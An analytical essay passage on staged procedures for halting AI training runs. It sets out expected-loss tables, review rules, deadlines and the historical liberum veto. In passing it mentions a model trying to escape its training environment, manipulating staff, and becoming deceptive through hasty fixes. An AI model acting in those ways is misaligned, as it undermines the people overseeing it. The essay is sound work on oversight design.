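The case for accepting a bias toward stopping therefore depends mainly on the chance of irreparable harm, the length of the stop and what rivals do during it. Only the length is fully under a company's control. In the example, two people could put the chance that an hour's stop prevents disaster at 1 in 8 and 1 in 7,000 and still agree that one person's alarm justifies stopping. Before accepting a six-week stop, they would also have to agree that the danger is serious and that rivals won't cancel out the benefit.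 An indefinite stop needs far more support than one person's alarm.

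## Letting one person start a halt and a group prolong it

A developer can let anyone start a halt but require more agreement as the halt gets longer, since one person's alarm may justify stopping for an hour but not for six weeks. Hastings-Woodhouse worked out a version of this in 2025 for a scenario in which the US government takes over the development of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas) and runs it as a single project. She takes no position on whether the government should do so.

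### From one engineer to the board

Under the procedure, any member of the technical staff, however junior, can halt a training run immediately if they suspect that the model poses an extreme and imminent risk, for example by trying to break out of its training environment. They tell one designated contact, who carries out the instruction. Senior staff take turns as the contact, and whoever is on duty stays away from the model so that it can't manipulate them.

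Within the hour, she sends a report justifying the halt to two internal teams. One checks whether the project follows its safety rules, and the other estimates how much risk it is taking. If the threat seems credible, the case goes to the project's board and a senior government official within several more hours. Longer halts need approval from more senior people, and the board makes the final decision on whether to resume. Before work resumes, technical teams must give the board a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that continuing is safe.

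The board also controls planned checkpoints before and after pretraining, before staff start using the model internally, and before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power. Work continues past a checkpoint only if a supermajority of the board votes for it. Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests requiring a supermajority to resume training after a pause, and a simple majority for less risky decisions that are easy to reverse.

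She wants staff to have immediate authority because an AI system might improve itself far beyond human ability within hours or even minutes. She calls this speculative but thinks it may be hard to rule out in advance, and an engineer who had to wait for permission could be too late. She recognizes that somebody could use a false safety concern to sabotage the project, and expects that requiring senior approval to prolong a halt beyond an hour would limit the damage. Alternatively, staff could submit pause requests, which the internal teams would have to review within a short time.

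### What the second look is worth

The halting model can test this design. Suppose five engineers look at a run that is equally likely to be good (V = +1) or bad (V = −1), and each misjudges it 15.9% of the time. A short halt of good work loses 1 unit of value, a long one loses 100, failing to stop bad work loses 10,000, and correct stops lose nothing. Any engineer can start a short halt. During the halt, all five look again, and a majority decides whether to resume or impose a long halt. The errors in their estimates of V are half as large as before, so each engineer is wrong only 2.3% of the time, and the majority is wrong in about one review in 8,800.

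At least one of the five engineers halts a good run 58% of the time, for an average loss of 0.58, but the review hardly ever prolongs the halt. A bad run can continue because all five engineers miss the danger at first, for an average loss of 1.0, or because the review wrongly clears it, for an average loss of 1.1.

| Rule | Average cost of a good run | Average cost of a bad run | Expected cost |
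|---|---|---|---|
| A majority must agree at first look to impose a long halt | 3.1 | 310 | 157 |
| Any one person can impose a long halt | 58 | 1.0 | 29 |
| Any two people can impose a long halt | 18 | 28 | 23 |
| One person starts a short halt, and a majority decides after a better look | 0.6 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

The staged halt produces about one-seventeenth the loss of the best rule without a review, which lets any two people impose a long halt. It keeps an advantage even when bad runs are rare. If only one run in a hundred is bad, its loss is 0.6, compared with 6.2 for a first-look majority, which is then the best of the other rules.

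Most of this gain comes from the engineers judging better on the second look. Suppose they judge no better than before, although their mistakes are new ones. If a majority decides, the expected loss rises back to 157, because the majority wrongly clears 3.1% of the bad runs. The best rule for such a poor review is to let any one of the five prolong the halt, which gives an expected loss of 18. This keeps less than a quarter of the gain, but it is still slightly better than 23, because a good run now faces a long halt only if somebody raises a false alarm at both looks.

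If the engineers learn nothing during the short halt and repeat their first opinions, the rest of the benefit disappears too. The best staged rule then does slightly worse than letting any two people impose a long halt immediately, because the short halts are wasted. The short halt is therefore useful because it gives engineers time to learn, and an hour would be little help to an engineer whose concern takes weeks to test.

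A good review also makes it much less important how many people can start a halt. If twenty people can start one and five of them conduct the review, the expected loss is 1.1, compared with 48 if any one of the twenty could impose a long halt. The twenty will interrupt nearly every good run, but each interruption adds a loss of only 1.

On the same figures, if the run continued while the five engineers reviewed a pause request, the project would avoid losing 0.58 to short halts on a good run, but it would lose 10,000 whenever a bad run did its harm during the review. If good and bad runs are equally likely, an immediate halt is better when a bad run has more than about a 1 in 17,000 chance of doing its harm during the review. If one run in a hundred is bad, that chance has to be above about 1 in 175. Hastings-Woodhouse's argument for immediate authority therefore requires some real chance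 of a disaster within the hour, but the disaster doesn't have to be likely.

Relying on a single contact is a weakness. If the contact fails to carry out one instruction in a hundred, perhaps because of missed calls, the expected loss rises from 1.4 to about 51. Adding a second contact who could act alone, and who failed just as rarely and for unrelated reasons, would reduce it to 1.9.

### If the reviewers can't agree

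Suppose three of five reviewers vote to resume the work and two vote against. The work resumes under a simple majority but stays stopped if four votes are required, so any two reviewers can prolong the halt. The next table gives the expected loss from the staged halt for each number of votes needed to resume, at even odds. In the last column, half the variance in the reviewers' errors at the second look comes from a shared cause, such as a test they all trust.

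| Votes needed to resume (of 5) | Independent errors | Half the variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 | 33 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 5.0 |

A supermajority of four is best when the reviewers' errors are independent. If they share errors, they are more likely to clear a bad run together, so it is worth listening to even a lone objector. In both columns, Hastings-Woodhouse's supermajority does better than a simple majority. But if only one run in a hundred is bad, a simple majority does slightly better in both cases. Her stricter rule suits a project in which dangerous runs are fairly common or a missed stop does much more than 100 times the harm of a long halt. She is writing about threats to humanity's survival, so she could reasonably assume that a missed stop would be that harmful.

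The reviewers may also run out of time before they reach a conclusion. On Toyota's assembly line, and under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, work stops if nobody clears the alarm in time. In the example, suppose the reviewers still know only that at least one of five engineers raised an alarm. Staying stopped is then the better default if more than about one run in 174 is bad. If bad runs are rarer than that, the project would lose more from long halts of good work than it saved by preventing disasters.

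A project could also choose an outcome between the two. The board in Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal can approve a model's internal use for some purposes but not others. If the reviewers can't agree about internet access, for example, the work could resume without it.

### Who reviews, and does the stopper vote?

The engineers who review a halt know the run well, but they may share the mistake that made it look safe. For concerns less urgent than an emergency halt, Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a separate channel modeled on one at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. There, a panel of three people with relevant expertise, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, examines the objection. The employee can stay anonymous by having someone else speak for her, and she can appeal if she thinks the panel hasn't dealt with her concern.

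A project could use a similar panel for halts. Suppose three outsiders review the halt, and their errors are independent and half as large as the engineers' errors at first look. If any two of the three can resume the work, the expected loss is 8.5. That is higher than for five engineers with independent errors, but much lower than the 33 for five engineers who share half the variance in their errors. If all three outsiders must agree to resume, the expected loss falls to 2.8.

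But outsiders must learn about the run before they can judge it. If they are no more accurate than the engineers were at first, and two of them can resume the work, the expected cost is about 340. An outside panel is therefore better suited to the later stages of a halt than to the first hour, unless its members already follow the project closely.

It is also hard to decide whether the engineer who called the halt should vote on prolonging it. She may have evidence that nobody else has, but she may also find it hard to admit she was wrong after stopping the run in front of everyone. If she doesn't vote, the other four can split evenly. The expected loss is 1.1 if a tie keeps the work stopped and 16 if a tie resumes it.

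Letting the engineer vote does little harm under a simple majority. Even if she always votes to stay stopped, whatever the review finds, the work resumes when three of the other four want it to, just as it would if she had no vote and a tie kept the work stopped. But if resuming requires all five votes, an engineer who always votes to stay stopped can impose a long halt alone, and the expected loss rises to about 30. A project that wants unanimity should therefore hear her evidence without giving her a vote.

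The project also needs a rule for repeated halts. If the person who started a halt could start another as soon as the reviewers voted to resume, repeated short halts could delay the work as much as a long one. Requiring new evidence for a second halt on the same run would prevent this, although somebody would have to decide quickly what counts as new.

### How long should a review last?

If a short halt in the example lasts an hour and the harm grows steadily with time, a review that takes four days to clear a good run does as much harm as a long halt. Without a deadline, one person could therefore impose a long halt just because nobody had finished checking her concern. IBM had a procedure like this until chief executive Louis Gerstner abolished it in the early 1990s. Any department head could block a company-wide strategy by declaring a "non-concur", and the dispute then went up through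 the hierarchy, often for several months.

Hastings-Woodhouse gives a timetable for reporting a halt to the board, but not for the board's decision. She cites a US government system for urgent intelligence that, in its first year, cut the time critical information took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Reporting is probably the easier part, because finding out whether a model is safe can take far longer.

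The model in *Voting behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Ginzburg, 2024) seems to support deadlines directly. Two factions must agree on a project that burdens both but benefits only one, and they don't yet know which. While they wait, news may arrive that identifies the winner, and the loser then blocks the project forever. One faction's odds improve as long as no news arrives, so it keeps delaying, sometimes until the other is about to withdraw its support. The factions often learn more than is best, and never less. A deadline, after which they can no longer approve the project, is often best because it makes them agree sooner.

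Ginzburg's model doesn't fit engineers who share a goal, because information does harm in the model by turning one faction against the project. In a review of a halted run, everyone uses the information to judge whether the work is good. People with the same goal would always want more of it if learning took no time or effort, as Ginzburg says of earlier models of such committees. A deadline that made reviewers approve the work before they had learned enough would defeat the purpose of the halt. The model would be more relevant if two companies or countries ran a project together and each suspected that the other would get most of the benefit.

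*Collective Sampling* (Zhou, 2023) is a better match. The members of a group see the same evidence as it arrives, lose more the longer the inquiry runs, and decide together when to end it. In one version, they would all prefer the same option if they knew the facts, but they differ in how much they care about each kind of mistake. Reviewers could easily differ in this way if one worries more about a disaster and another about a delay.

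Zhou finds that the group learns too little if any one member can end the inquiry. Each member knows that another may end it before it has produced anything useful, so continuing is worth less to her and she gives up earlier. If everyone has to agree to end it, the group never learns too little. It may learn too much, but not always, because members who expect others to prolong the inquiry may want to finish sooner. In the version with two members, they learn more than either would want alone only if they fail to coordinate.

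Between these extremes, an inquiry tends to last longer when more people must agree to end it. When ending it takes more than a simple majority, it often lasts longer still if the members disagree more about how bad each mistake would be. Reviews are therefore most likely to drag on when they need a supermajority of people with very different priorities, and a review by Hastings-Woodhouse's board could easily be one of these.

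However, longer reviews can lead to better decisions. *Deliberating collective decisions* (2018) models committees that gather evidence until enough members vote for one of two options. In the model, rules closer to unanimity lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions. Impatient members have disproportionate influence, and more so under a majority rule than under a supermajority rule. In a halted AI project, the impatient members may be those whose training run is idle. The model also suggests letting a moderate chairman decide how long to deliberate, which every member of a balanced committee would prefer to requiring unanimity.

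In Zhou's model, the number of people who must agree to end the inquiry can differ from the number needed to choose an option. A project could similarly let a moderate chair decide when the reviewers have seen enough, but still require four of the five to agree before work resumes. This would limit the delay without making it easier to restart dangerous work.

Deadlines have drawbacks even when everybody wants the same thing. Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn (2014), in *Delay and Deadlines*, model partners on a common project who know privately whether their own efforts have succeeded. When the deadline is far away, those who haven't succeeded leave the work to others. When it is close, those who have succeeded keep quiet so that their partners will keep trying. Their working paper *Time to Decide* applies similar reasoning to groups that gather information before a decision. A tighter deadline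 can make these groups take longer on average, although it can also make them more accurate. A project could make reviewers less likely to leave the work to others by giving each of them a specific test to run. Keeping quiet would be more dangerous in a review of a halt, because the withheld result may be the one that shows the run is unsafe.

If the reviewers also have conflicting interests, some delay can help. *Optimal deadlines for agreements* (Damiano, Li and Suen, 2012) finds that costly delay can make negotiators share more of what they know. A deadline can also lead them to stop making concessions until the last moment, or altogether. For intermediate levels of conflict, the best deadline allows some time but not an unlimited amount. *Optimal delay in committees* (Damiano, Li and Suen, 2021) models a committee that has to wait after each disagreement, and finds that the wait shouldn't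 be the longest possible every time.

These models don't give a number of hours for an AI review, because that depends on how quickly the reviewers can learn. In the example, suppose keeping the run idle for another hour of review loses 1. If the reviewers would otherwise resume work that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being bad, they risk an average loss of 10, so the hour is worthwhile if it has more than a 1 in 10 chance of catching a bad run. Once the risk falls below 1 in 10,000, even a perfect test isn't worth another hour. It would therefore be sensible to let the reviewers extend a deadline if they name the test they are waiting for.

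A fixed deadline can also encourage a superficial repair. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that hastily correcting a model's bad behavior can reinforce it, for example by making the model deceptive. Engineers who must finish within the hour might stop the behavior they can see and report that the problem is solved.

### A refusal that nobody reviewed

The Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth let a single legislator stop parliament without needing a group's approval to prolong the halt. From the mid-seventeenth century, any member of its parliament, the Sejm, could end the session by calling out that he did not allow it to continue. Using this right, the *liberum veto* (Latin for "free veto"), also canceled everything the session had already passed. The right rested on the idea that all noblemen were equal, so that a majority could not overrule even one of them.

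At first, a veto struck down only one law, and the other members often persuaded or frightened the objector into withdrawing it. In 1652 one deputy refused to let the Sejm continue past its time limit, which set a precedent. In 1669 another ended a session before it finished its work, and in 1688 a session broke up before its proceedings began. The Sejm met about 150 times between 1573 and 1763, and 53 of those sessions passed no legislation. The historian Jacek Jędruch attributes 32 of the 53 to the veto. Only one session passed any laws in the thirty years from 1734.

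Members eventually got around the veto by holding the Sejm as a "confederated" session, where it did not apply. Reforms in the 1760s introduced majority voting on most economic and tax matters, and in 1791 a confederated session adopted the constitution of May 3, which abolished the veto. The veto's defenders point out that it had put limits on the king and helped to protect religious tolerance, both of which much of Europe lacked at the time.

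The Sejm is imperfect evidence about the unilateralist's curse. Its deputies represented regions with different interests, and for much of the period they answered to local assemblies for their votes. Russia and Prussia bribed some of them to block reforms that would have strengthened the country. A bribed deputy hasn't misjudged the value of a law, so the 32 lost sessions don't measure how often honest people stop good work by mistake.

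The Sejm is better evidence of how much damage one dishonest person can do when nobody can review a refusal. A foreign government could destroy the work of a whole session by bribing just one deputy. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's procedure, bribing one engineer would stop a run for about an hour. To keep it stopped, the government would also have to block a supermajority of the board, which would take two more bribes if the board had five members and needed four votes to resume.
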